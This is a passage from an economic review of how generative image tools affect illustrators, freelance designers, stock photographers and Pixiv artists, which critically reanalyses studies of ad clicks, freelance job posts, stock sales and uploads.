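*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compares AI images with advertisers' own in ads run through Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites and released a free image tool based on Stable Diffusion 2 in July 2023. People clicked on 0.76 per cent of displays of ads with AI images, against 0.65 per cent for the others. But advertisers who try a new tool may be better at advertising in general, so the researchers compared 4,633 ads in sets that the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign. Within these sets, the difference was no longer significant. AI images got more clicks only if they did not look AI-made, and people judged more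 than 45 per cent of the AI images to be definitely or probably human-made.

Even an average difference of zero hurts the suppliers of paid images, because an advertiser who gets as many clicks from a free image has little reason to keep paying.

AI images did better in later experiments. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises experiments in which fully generated ads drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than ads by human experts. Using AI to modify the experts' designs brought no significant improvement, which fits the experience of the designers who used Midjourney only for execution. Disclosing that an ad was AI-made reduced clicks by 31.5 per cent, so disclosure rules could protect some human work.

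INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports on an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. The click rate was 0.98 per cent for an AI system that had learned which images perform well, 0.78 per cent for an AI optimised only for looks, and 0.65 per cent for a professional designer. More than half of the first system's lead over the designer came from learning what people click on. The comparison used only one designer, and the gap was much smaller in a second test 18 months later, at 3.38 against 3.24 per cent.

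### Pictures are harder than text

Clicks are a narrow measure of illustration because clients also pay for originality. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (2025), Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues gave abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people and asked them to imagine and draw something from each. Stable Diffusion XL generated pictures from the same shapes, with or without an idea from a human participant. 255 people rated the pictures without knowing who or what had made them.

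The artists scored highest. Stable Diffusion XL, a model from 2023, did not differ significantly from the non-artists when it was given a human idea, but it came last when it worked alone. Its gap to the artists was nearly twice as large without the human idea. Language models often match or beat people on comparable verbal tests. Newer image models would probably do better, but the experiment suggests that much of what raters valued came from the idea rather than the rendering. GPT-4o's ratings of the same images showed no significant difference between the human and AI ones, which is a reason to distrust studies that use a model to judge pictures.

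Most of the productivity figures quoted for generative AI come from studies of language models. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of roughly 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, mostly with GPT-based tools. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Neither the designers' results nor the image ratings justify applying those figures to illustration.

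### Artists who chose to adopt

An early study, Zhou and Lee's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (Boston University, 2024), followed artists on an art-sharing platform before and after they adopted tools such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The artists posted twice as many works in the first month, then settled at about 25 per cent above their old level. The rate at which viewers marked their work as a favourite rose by up to 50 per cent over time.

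The adopters' most novel subjects became more novel, but their average subject became less so. Their visual style became less novel, both at its peak and on average. A follow-up by Zhou, Lee and Gu, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, compared adopters with similar artists who had not adopted. A small group of adopters contributed more novel works in total because they posted much more, but the proportion of novel works fell.

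The 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the artists chose whether and when to adopt. An artist about to start a series of forty fantasy portraits has more reason to try Midjourney that month than one about to go on holiday. The first artist's output would have risen anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Matching her with an artist who used to post equally often does not help if the other artist has no such plans. People who expect to benefit from a tool are also the most likely to adopt it, so the reluctant majority might gain less. A count of posts also does not measure working time, since a picture that took ten minutes counts the same as one that took a week.

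### From a faster step to a faster project

Even a reliable figure for drawing would overstate the saving on a commission, since drawing is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which drawing takes 40, and an image generator makes the drawing four times faster:

| Step | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and client meetings | 15 | 15 |
| Research and selecting ideas | 10 | 10 |
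| Drawing | 40 | 10 |
| Correction and client revisions | 25 | 25 |
| Rights checks and final files | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** |

If drawing takes 40 hours of a 100-hour project, cutting drawing time by 75 per cent shortens the whole project by only 30 per cent. Even if drawing were instant, the other work would still take 60 hours. In general, if a step takes a share p of the project and becomes k times faster, the project takes 1 − p + p/k of its original time. If sorting through fifty generated options and repairing errors adds 10 hours, the saving falls from 30 to 20 per cent.

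A smaller time saving weakens the case for both job losses and job growth. In the simplest market from the theory section, which starts with five workers and has a price elasticity of 0.5, a 75 per cent saving would cut employment to 2.5 workers and a 30 per cent saving would cut it to 4.2. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would rise to ten workers with the 75 per cent saving and to six with the 30 per cent saving.

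The time spent on other steps may also change, though. In *Beyond Generation*, Kawa (2026) logged the hours behind two picture books of 15 illustrations each, one drawn by hand in 2020 and the other made with Midjourney in 2026. The main drawing stage fell from 1,203.6 hours to 1.2, and the whole book from 2,162.8 hours to 320.4, a saving of 85 per cent. Drawing accounted for about two thirds of the hours saved. Another fifth came from retouching, which fell from 603 hours to 235, and much of the rest came from planning and writing, where language models helped.

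Retouching then made up 73 per cent of the remaining work. Kawa spent 72 hours making the style consistent across pages, 61 on continuity between scenes and 44 on faces and expressions, but only 12 on removing local errors and evening out textures. Most of this retouching was work that a single spot illustration hardly needs.

These are one illustrator's records of two different books, six years apart, and no independent reviewer compared their quality. The log excludes time spent building custom software, taking breaks and thinking. The generator also drew on about 200 of Kawa's earlier artworks for style, which a newcomer would not have. The 85 per cent saving is therefore evidence of what an established illustrator with a suitable archive can achieve, but a poor basis for predicting what illustrators in general would save.

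Better tools may also reduce the time spent on communication. *GenTune* (2025) describes an interface that lets environment designers trace which part of a prompt produced which part of an image. Designers at two studios reported spending much less time explaining their intentions to clients and directors, although this was their own impression.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects, using 240 freelance jobs in fields including graphic design, animation, architecture and audio. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 16.1 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent eight months earlier. This figure covers many fields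 besides illustration. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such test projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The test also doesn't include clients who change their minds after seeing a first version.

### Prices, hiring and the use of saved time

The design of each experiment largely determined what people could do with any time they saved. Ju and Aral offered prizes that rewarded making more ads, so participants used the spare time to make more. In the Figma trial, participants were finished once they had matched the reference picture, and they earned nothing for further polish. The designers in the Midjourney trial were free to keep working and did so. None of these trials offered the choices a real studio has, such as taking on another client, enlarging the project, sending staff home early or cutting a job.

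No participant in the trials negotiated a fee with a client, and no employer decided how many participants to keep. The trials also compared people with a tool to people without one, so they cannot show what happens to fees once every illustrator has the same generator.

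## Marketplaces for commissioned work

Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork record the hiring and payment that the trials left out. A client posts a job description, tags it with the required skills (for example, "logo design" or "Photoshop") and names a budget. Freelancers bid, and the client hires one of them or nobody. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) covers a large, unnamed marketplace where the average post drew 26 bids, half of the posts offered $168 or less, and as few as a quarter led to a hire.

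Clients can cut freelance work before employers cut staff because freelance contracts are short. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, in which Hui and colleagues summarise their Upwork study, adds that employees also have emails, meetings and other tasks. A freelance contract for one picture involves little other work, so a loss on Upwork doesn't imply an equal loss in a design department. The loss may also fall outside the client's country, since freelancers bid from all over the world, including Bangladesh and Kenya.

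### Fewer jobs per freelancer on Upwork

Hui and colleagues collected public Upwork profiles in April 2023, including each freelancer's job history on the site. They kept freelancers who had completed at least one job and worked in a single field, which left about 81,000 for the analysis of image generators. Only 14 per cent of these were in the United States. The affected group offered design, image editing or art. The comparison group worked in other fields, excluding writing and editing because ChatGPT was about to disrupt them.

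From April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, the image freelancers started 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month than the comparison group's trend would predict, and earned 5.2 per cent less. The estimates have been stable across versions of the research. An early draft, *Short Term Effects of Generative AI Employment* (2023), reported that writers' jobs fell by 2 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent after ChatGPT's release. The Brookings summary of the published article gives 2 and 5 per cent and describes the effect of the image tools as identical.

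The clearest change was in the share of freelancers who found any work, which is the closest the study comes to measuring headcount. In an average month, 24 per cent of the freelancers started a job, and the tools lowered that chance by 1.4 percentage points for image workers. Among those who found work, the number of jobs fell by 1.8 per cent and earnings by 2.8 per cent, but neither change was significant at the 5 per cent level.

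The earnings estimate is less secure than the jobs estimate, because it moves a good deal when the method changes:

| Version of the analysis | Jobs per month | Monthly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −2.1% | −5.2% |
| No adjustment for ratings and past work | −3.2% | −2.2% (not significant) |
| Freelancers matched on past work, rates and education | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Same freelancers compared with the previous year | −4.3% | −17.0% |

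The last version can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed between 2021 and 2022, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online work, so the 17 per cent deserves little weight. In a typical month about three quarters of the freelancers also started no job, so the researchers measured earnings on a scale that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros. The percentage then depends partly on the currency unit, and the same losses would look larger in cents than in dollars, so the direction of the earnings effect is more believable than its size.

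### A larger fall in job posts

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), the published version of the study of the unnamed marketplace, reports a much bigger effect, with 17 per cent fewer posts for image work. In the 2024 draft, the researchers used an algorithm to group posts from July 2021 to July 2023 by skills that clients often requested together. They then compared two image groups, graphic design and 3D modelling, with data entry, audio and video work, before and after 20 July 2022. Posts fell by about 18 per cent in graphic design and 16 per cent in 3D modelling.

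An article for Imperial College London by Zhu, one of the three researchers, puts the fall at 13 per cent. The draft's estimate of 17 per cent covers a full year, and clients also had ChatGPT for most of that year. If the analysis stops at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the estimate drops to 13 per cent. The Imperial article describes an earlier and larger set of 1.7 million posts, so it may simply report an older version of the work.

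The 17 per cent figure is also the highest of the draft's four estimates for that year. Three other statistical methods gave 16, 12 and 10 per cent, and the last was only weakly significant. All four estimates are based on five clusters of work, which is a small number for judging how much of a difference is due to chance.

The clusters also include more than image work. Website design, HTML, PHP and WordPress are among the ten most common tags in the graphic design cluster. The 3D cluster includes AutoCAD, building architecture and Solidworks, a program for designing engineering parts. In 2022, Midjourney could not produce a working website or a drawing that a machinist could use. It therefore seems unlikely to have removed 16 per cent of 3D modelling jobs, and the size of that fall suggests that something else was reducing posts in both clusters.

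The draft's summary figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the main estimate:

| Type of work | Average log of weekly posts per country, before | After | Change | Share of all posts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 | 22.15% | 24.29% |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 | 5.45% | 5.95% |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 8.45% | 8.82% |
| Audio | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.87% | 1.06% |
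| Video | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 | 2.86% | 3.63% |

The log of the number of posts fell by an average of 0.34 for the two image clusters and 0.15 for the other three. The difference of 0.19 corresponds to 17 per cent fewer image posts relative to the other clusters. Calculated from shares of all posts, however, the relative fall was only about 1 per cent. Image work rose from 27.6 to 30.2 per cent of all posts and comparison work from 12.2 to 13.5 per cent, so there were 2.27 image posts for every comparison post before July 2022 and 2.24 afterwards.

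These two results can both be correct because they weight the posts differently. The 17 per cent gives equal weight to each type of work in each of 61 countries, however few posts it has, whereas the shares count every post once. Logarithms also compress changes in small counts, because researchers usually add one to every count first to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Demirci and colleagues presumably did this to handle weeks without posts.

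Suppose posts of every kind fall by 30 per cent for reasons unrelated to AI. In a country with 20 design posts a week, the number drops to 14, and the log of one plus the number of posts falls by 0.34. In a country with one audio post a week, the average drops to 0.7, and the same measure falls by about 0.16. The comparison would show a 16 per cent fall in design relative to audio, even though both fell by the same proportion.

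The published effect may still be real despite this arithmetic. One of the alternative methods, a model designed for counts that avoids the problem with logarithms, still gave an estimated fall of 12 per cent. Clients in countries with few posts may well have cut back more. But "17 per cent fewer posts" does not convey that the total volume of image work on the site held up about as well as the work the researchers compared it with.

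### No detectable fall in image submarkets

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied 1.6 million jobs posted on a leading platform between September 2021 and August 2023. It may be the same platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, since Demirci's team counted 2,712 different skill tags and Liu, Xu and colleagues counted 2,719. Their paper is mainly about ChatGPT, but an appendix examines image work. They grouped jobs into narrow submarkets by required skills and compared the image submarkets with others whose skills had little to do with language models.

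Between July and November 2022, posts in the image submarkets fell by a statistically insignificant 0.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. Bids and payments did not change significantly either. Liu and colleagues suggest that the image generators of the time may not have been powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of online jobs.

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the data are too noisy. The standard error here implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of −8 to +8 per cent for the change in posts. That range includes a fall of 2 per cent, like the one on Upwork, but excludes the 13 per cent fall that Demirci and colleagues found over almost the same months. For the total value of payments, the interval is −34 to +13 per cent, so the study provides almost no evidence about earnings. The method can detect large effects, such as the fall of about a fifth in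 posts in submarkets exposed to ChatGPT.

A second comparison continues to August 2023 but starts its "after" period in December 2022, following ChatGPT's launch. Its interval for the change in image posts runs from −11 to +1 per cent. However, the "before" period includes several months when people were already using Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. If clients had already cut back by November, the baseline would be too low and the comparison would understate the loss.

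### Why the estimates differ

| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Jobs started and earnings per freelancer | Posts | Posts, bids and payments |
| Image work | Design, image editing, art | Graphic design and 3D modelling clusters | Submarkets with image-related skills |
| Comparison | Other fields, except writing | Data entry, audio, video | Skills far from language models |
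| Start of the "after" period | April 2022 | 20 July 2022 | July 2022 |
| Main result | −2.1% jobs, −5.2% earnings | −17% posts (−13% before ChatGPT) | −0.2% posts, not significant |

The early start date probably lowers the Upwork estimate, because few clients could have used DALL-E 2 or Midjourney in the first months of the "after" period. According to the timeline in Demirci and colleagues, Midjourney arrived in July 2022 and DALL-E 2 opened to the general public in September.

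Posts can also fall much faster than hires. Suppose that 100 posts lead to 25 hires, and that 17 clients stop posting because they try an image generator instead. If only one of those clients would have hired someone, posts fall by 17 per cent, while hires fall from 25 to 24, or 4 per cent.

Collecting profiles afterwards also misses the work lost by freelancers who have closed their accounts. For example, 50 freelancers might share 100 jobs, two each. If jobs fall to 83 and eight freelancers close their accounts, the remaining 42 average 1.98 jobs each. A researcher who sees only their profiles finds a fall of 1 per cent in jobs per freelancer, although the market shrank by 17 per cent. Hui and colleagues could not see closed accounts, but they could see people who stopped working and left their profiles up, so the real gap between the measured and actual falls is smaller than in this example.

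The choice of comparison group also affects the result, especially when the group includes video. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, which reports on research by Teutloff and colleagues, found that freelance jobs increased in more creative forms of text and video production after ChatGPT. If AI helped to create some of the demand for video work, using video as an unaffected baseline exaggerates the fall in design. Compared with data entry alone, the image clusters' share of posts rose by about 5 per cent. Data entry is not a safe baseline either, because language models can do some of it.

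None of these differences explains the whole disagreement, and the autumn 2022 results of the two studies that may share a platform remain hard to reconcile. Overall, the evidence favours a small loss for image freelancers in the first year, perhaps a few per cent of paid jobs. The case for a double-digit fall depends on counting job posts rather than hires, and on giving a handful of audio posts in a small country the same weight as hundreds of design posts in a large one.

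### Does skill protect freelancers?

Hui and colleagues tested whether six signs of quality protected image freelancers on Upwork: number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level earlier clients had requested, a "Top Rated" badge, hourly rate and success rate. Freelancers who ranked higher on any of these did not do significantly better than others. Those with higher past earnings, higher requested skill levels or better success rates lost significantly more.

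The regression on past earnings implies roughly the following changes for image freelancers:

| Past earnings on Upwork | Jobs per month | Monthly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | −3% | −8% |
| $10,000 | −5% | −14% |

The regression uses a logarithmic scale for past earnings, so the extra 1.1 per cent loss of jobs goes with past earnings about 2.7 times as high. The paper's text instead describes an extra 1.1 per cent loss for every 1 per cent of additional past earnings. That can't be right, since a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another would then lose most of her work.

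One explanation is that weaker freelancers used the tools to catch up. Another is that the best freelancers kept charging more while clients had a cheap alternative. Hui and colleagues had no data on who used AI, so they could not test either explanation.

Part of the pattern may also be an artefact of the scale used in the study, on which the same proportional loss looks larger for a busy freelancer than for one who gets one job a year. If so, freelancers with more past jobs should also show larger losses, but the number of past jobs made no significant difference. The researchers also observed the badge, the hourly rate and the success rate only in April 2023, when the tools could already have influenced them. The evidence that top freelancers were not protected is therefore stronger than the evidence that they suffered more.

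An older study, Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023), appears to contradict both. It examined a design-contest site, where several designers submit work and the client normally pays only the winner, that introduced an automated system for making logos. Lower-tier designers left the site, while more capable ones moved to complex contests where they did not compete directly with the AI.

The two studies mostly measure different things. The Upwork study measured how much work freelancers lost, and the contest study followed where designers went. The Upwork sample included only freelancers with a single line of work, about 85 per cent of the total, so it left out anyone who had spread into several fields. It also had no data on those who had closed their accounts. A skilled designer can lose simple logo jobs at the same rate as everybody else, or faster because she charges more, and still have better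 alternatives. If the weakest designers leave altogether, the low-earning freelancers who remain in later data will also look more resilient than the original group was.

Liu and colleagues found a similar shift after ChatGPT's launch, in text and programming work rather than pictures. Freelancers with better ratings, or who earned more per bid, were more likely to shift towards programming jobs. Among freelancers with some earlier income, those who shifted had no significant loss of earnings, while those who did not lost about 19 per cent. Some of that gap surely reflects differences between the freelancers who chose to shift and those who did not. The analysis covers only people who bid both before and after the launch, about 7 per cent of all bidders, so it leaves out everyone who stopped bidding when ChatGPT launched.

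Yiu and colleagues (2026) likewise describe freelancers bidding for higher-value contracts. This is a sensible response to losing simple jobs, but it doesn't show that there is enough higher-value work for everyone who wants it. When more designers bid for the same complex contracts, some who would have won them before will lose.

The effect on demand depends on the kind of job as well as the freelancer's ability. In the submarkets that Liu and colleagues classed as exposed to ChatGPT, posts fell by about 26 per cent for low-budget jobs and 17 per cent for high-budget ones. The University of Copenhagen reports an average fall of around 24 per cent in areas where ChatGPT could largely take over, but more than 50 per cent for property descriptions and "about us" pages. Jobs in machine learning and chatbot development increased. Comparable figures for images might show a collapse in demand for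 stock-style product scenes but stable demand for character design, which a single estimate for "graphic design" would average together.

Skill seems to protect freelancers mainly by helping them move to other work. There is little evidence that it lets them keep their existing work at the same price. This protection depends on the tools' limits. The automated logo system did not handle complex contests, and the image generators of 2022 did not handle work that needed the same character more than once. People still did that work, but current tools can do much more of it, so an experienced illustrator today may have to move further from her original work than the designers in these studies did.

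### Old data and missing commissions

The data behind the estimates for image work all end in 2023 or earlier. Losses on Upwork were still growing at the end of the data, so the 2 per cent fall is an early estimate. Liu and colleagues also found a growing effect for ChatGPT.

More recent marketplace research addresses other questions. Yiu and colleagues studied bidding, and a report by OpenAI and Upwork covers task bundles and budgets. Adding three years of posts to the older studies and using the same method would understate any loss, because AI can now do much of the data entry, coding, audio and video work that served as the unaffected comparison.

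Average pay on these sites can also rise without any client paying more for the same work. The Imperial College London article reports that rates rose very slightly in writing and coding jobs that were prone to automation, and Zhu suggests this was because AI had replaced the simpler jobs. Suppose a site has eight jobs at $50 and two at $500, an average of $140. If four of the $50 jobs disappear, the average rises to $200. The draft by Demirci and colleagues partly avoids this problem by following the same employers over time, and budgets still rose by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison work. But an employer could raise her own average by posting fewer small jobs and the same large ones. The draft reports no equivalent figure for image work.

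Some work continues off the platform. A client who finds a good illustrator on Upwork may email her directly the next time, which appears in the site's data as a lost contract even though she has the same amount of work. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other, so work moving off the platform is probably not the main cause of their result. It could still matter for established illustrators with regular clients, the group whose losses on the site looked largest.

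Most of the commissions described at the start of this report never pass through such a marketplace. Publishers approach illustrators or their agents directly, often based on a portfolio, and pay much more than the typical marketplace budget of $168. Researchers can measure a drop in job posts on a platform, but nobody counts the direct commissions lost when an art director generates a cover herself.

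## Marketplaces for finished images

AI use is easier to track in stock catalogues than in direct commissions, because catalogues list every image on offer and some require sellers to label those made with AI. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) counted about 313 million AI images in Adobe's catalogue and 342 million others. Sellers had uploaded almost as many AI images in three years as other images in the previous twenty.

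A catalogue can grow that fast without sales rising much. The new images may go unsold, or they may sell to people who would otherwise have licensed a photograph. Economists call the second outcome crowding out, meaning that less human-made work is offered or sold because AI-made work competes with it. Crowding out can happen while the overall market grows, as it did on one large stock platform.

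### A platform that admitted AI images to some markets

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an unnamed platform with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept labelled AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Because of copyright concerns, it excluded AI images from editorial content, which includes pictures that show real brands. AI images could appear in searches for "tennis ball" but not "Starbucks". Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market and compared 1,445 keywords open to AI images with 395 brand names. Their sample contained 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists.

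Every image on the platform costs the same. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives a royalty of 33 per cent of the net price of each one. On a $30 plan that covers ten images, the royalty is about $1 per image. Neither AI sellers nor photographers could compete by lowering their prices. Pass-through of cost savings to buyers was therefore zero, and any growth in sales had to come from something other than cheaper images.

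The paper's introduction reports that AI raised the number of new images by 78 per cent and sales by 39 per cent, but both figures are raw coefficients from regressions on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient of 0.786 means that the number of images grew by a factor of e^0.786, or 2.19, which is an increase of 119 per cent. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, has since published revised estimates:

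| Monthly outcome per keyword | 2025 introduction | 2025 coefficients, converted | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | Not given as a percentage | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Active non-AI artists | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI images sold | Not given as a percentage | −32% | −28% |

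In all the estimates, total sales grew and people who worked without AI sold less. The size of the growth is much less certain than the size of their loss, because the platform shows whether an image has ever sold but not when. The main analysis assumes that images sell in the month of upload. When Goldberg and Lam spread the sales over later months, the growth in total sales shrinks from 48 to 13 per cent, while the fall in non-AI sales stays at about a third.

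Before the policy, artists uploaded an average of 37 new images a month to an open keyword, and about 8 of these sold. A version of the analysis without logarithms implies that AI added 53 images a month but only 3.4 sales, and the gain in sales is barely statistically significant. Sales of non-AI images fell by 3.5. So AI images sold about seven copies a month, and roughly half of those sales replaced sales of human work. Some of the other sales may have cost buyers nothing extra, since a subscriber who used to download six of the ten images her plan allows can download all ten for the same fee.

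Brand keywords are an imperfect comparison group. Before the policy, buyers had licensed 82 per cent of new brand images, against 24 per cent of the images in open keywords, so the two markets already differed considerably, although their trends were similar. Photographers who wanted to avoid AI could also have moved from open keywords such as "tennis ball" to brand keywords such as "Starbucks", which would raise the comparison group's output and exaggerate the loss in open keywords. Goldberg and Lam repeated the comparison with extra weight on the brand keywords whose images least resembled those in open keywords, and found effects in the same direction.

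With fixed prices, sales per artist are a rough guide to royalties per artist. In the 2025 estimates, non-AI sales fell by 32 per cent and the number of non-AI artists by 22 per cent, so sales per remaining artist fell by about 12 per cent. In the 2026 revision, the falls are 28 and 29 per cent, and sales per remaining artist hardly change. The revised figures would mean that fewer artists sold images but those who stayed earned about as much as before, on average. The published estimates don't settle whether the remaining artists lost income.

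### Search and congestion

Goldberg and Lam's model explains how total sales can grow while each image becomes harder to sell. Artists decide whether to offer an image and whether to make it with AI. Buyers decide whether the catalogue is worth searching, which takes effort, then look at one image at random and buy it if it suits them. A larger catalogue attracts more buyers, but it also gives every image more competitors:

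chance that an image sells = (buyers searching ÷ images on offer) × chance that a buyer who sees it buys it

These invented figures show a market before AI and three possible outcomes:

| | Images | Buyers searching | Share who buy | Sales | Chance per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 250 | 25% |
| AI images as good as the others | 2,000 | 800 | 50% | 400 | 20% |
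| AI images much worse | 2,000 | 600 | 35% | 210 | 10.5% |
| AI images much better | 2,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 30% |

If AI images are much worse than human-made ones, buyers come across so many unsuitable pictures that sales fall despite the larger catalogue. Goldberg and Lam call this congestion. If AI images are much better, even the remaining human artists gain, because many more buyers arrive.

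The platform's results are closest to the case where AI and human images are about equally good, with perhaps a small advantage for AI. Total sales rose, but a new image's chance of selling fell by about five percentage points. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 images in that row come from AI. The 800 human images then make 160 sales, down from the original 250, so sales of human images fall by 36 per cent while the market grows by 60 per cent.

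At a royalty of $1 per sale, a drop in the chance of sale from 24 to 19 per cent cuts the expected first royalty on a new image from 24 cents to 19. This hurts a photographer who has to travel or hire a model for each shoot much more than someone who can generate a hundred images in an afternoon and make up the loss in volume.

Real buyers don't pick images at random, and the platform gives them filters for AI images and several ways to rank results. The filters and rankings probably kept congestion lower than the model would predict. The outcome therefore depends on the platform's design as well as the quality of the pictures, and a catalogue with poor filters and no labels might have lost buyers.

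### Niche subjects and pictures of people

Goldberg and Lam split the keywords by size, at a median of 374 images, and by whether they mainly returned pictures of people. Their coefficients imply these changes after the platform admitted AI:

| Keywords | New images | New non-AI images | Non-AI artists | Images sold | Non-AI images sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | −13% | −18% | +63% | −23% |
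| Large | +85% | −25% | −25% | +35% | −38% |
| Mainly people | +145% | −17% | −20% | +59% | −32% |
| Mainly without people | +87% | −23% | −24% | +33% | −31% |

Keywords with few pictures shifted further towards AI. Goldberg and Lam argue that many niche subjects had few pictures because the pictures were expensive to produce, not because nobody wanted them. A photographer may not recover the cost of a trip to an obscure festival if only three people a year license the result. A generator removes most of that cost, so sellers added pictures of these subjects, and buyers bought many of them.

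The paper's estimates imply that non-AI pictures still made up about a third of new images in small keywords, compared with about two fifths in large ones. The introduction therefore overstates the change when it describes niche markets as having tipped almost completely to AI. Human artists lost proportionally less in small keywords, because much of the AI work there met demand that nobody had served. The heaviest losses came in large keywords, where a buyer looking for a picture of a handshake or a sunset already had plenty to choose from.

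The evidence on pictures of people is also mixed. Keywords without people lost more non-AI artists and images, probably for legal reasons. Sellers must supply a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and a generated face might resemble a real person who has not signed one. Photographers who work with models can get these releases, which gives them an advantage that AI sellers find hard to match. But hiring models is expensive, so AI saves more money on pictures of people. Total uploads grew faster in keywords with people, and AI images made up a larger share of the new uploads there.

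Goldberg and Lam report in their introduction that variety increased by 28 to 35 per cent, but their main regression implies about 6 per cent, so a catalogue that doubles in size offers far less than twice the choice. They measured variety by converting each image into a list of numbers that represent its content, then calculating how widely a month's new images were spread around the earlier average for the same keyword. According to Goldberg's revision, AI images cluster in a few areas, which may limit their value to buyers, while non-AI artists have moved into niches.

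*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) quotes Goldberg's interpretation of the exits: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." The evidence for this is weak. The researchers measured quality with a model that used sales from before the policy to predict how likely an image was to sell. For non-AI images, this measure rose by only 0.12 points from an average of about 49. Sales among non-AI artists also became more concentrated, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of those who left had held a meaningful share of the market.

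### Newcomers and established illustrators on Pixiv

Artists on the stock platform who switch to AI disappear from the non-AI group without leaving the trade, so the figures above can't show how much of the growth came from new people. Kim and colleagues were able to measure this on Pixiv. They followed illustrators who had posted there before NovelAI's launch in October 2022 and found that fewer than 0.5 per cent went on to post mostly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch made 89.5 per cent of all AI posts. Newcomers who relied on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month each, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

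Established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists, whose work the tool could not yet imitate well. The total number of illustrations could still grow. Soon after the launch, AI supplied 22 per cent of them. As a rough estimate, if non-AI illustrations fell from 100 to 90 and AI supplied 22 per cent of the new total, that total would be 90 ÷ 0.78, or about 115, an increase of 15 per cent.

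The Pixiv findings bear on whether artists will use the time they save to make bigger projects. Output on the platform probably grew mainly because a small number of newcomers posted a great deal, while most established illustrators didn't openly use the tool. Some may have used it for sketches or backgrounds and finished the picture by hand, which the platform's AI label can miss. But the most experienced illustrators did not, as a group, become more prolific.

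Kim and colleagues also report a larger fall, of 14.3 per cent, for commercial illustrators, meaning those who linked to a shop or subscription page in more than half of their posts. That figure compares them with commercial comic artists, who were posting more than before. If non-commercial comic artists serve as the common baseline instead, the coefficients imply:

| | Illustrators | Comic artists |
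|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | −9% | 0 (baseline) |
| Commercial | −4% | +12% |

Commercial illustrators thus maintained their uploads better than hobbyists did. The 14.3 per cent figure represents a real loss only if their uploads would otherwise have grown as fast as those of commercial comic artists. That is possible, since both groups use Pixiv to advertise what they sell. The extra loss compared with hobbyists is also only weakly significant, so the paper provides limited evidence that people who depend on income from their art cut back most.

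Differences between more and less prolific illustrators were clearer. The most prolific 1 per cent, who had averaged more than 12 posts a month, cut their uploads by about 15 per cent. Most of the others in the upper half cut theirs by 7 to 10 per cent, while those in the bottom half posted about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced illustrators with sketches or details, though they describe this as speculative. A study that covers only well-known or busy artists is therefore likely to find a bigger fall than one that covers all artists.

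Viewers' attention changed much more than illustrators' output. Pixiv records when each user bookmarks a picture, so the researchers could count new bookmarks each month. Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28 to 32 per cent relative to comics. This comparison is less reliable than the one for uploads because illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch, possibly because of an unusually large comics fair in August. Still, viewers evidently liked the newcomers' work. In the first three months after upload, AI illustrations gained about 63 bookmarks a month, compared with about 75 for other illustrations.

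Losses were also larger where AI posts were more common. Most Pixiv artists draw characters from existing series and games, and some of these, such as the game *Genshin Impact*, attracted far more AI posts than others. For each series or game, Kim and colleagues divided monthly AI illustrations after the launch by monthly illustrations before it. An increase in this ratio from 0 to 0.5 was associated with about 45 per cent fewer bookmarks per picture and 7 per cent fewer uploads, although the result for uploads is only weakly significant.

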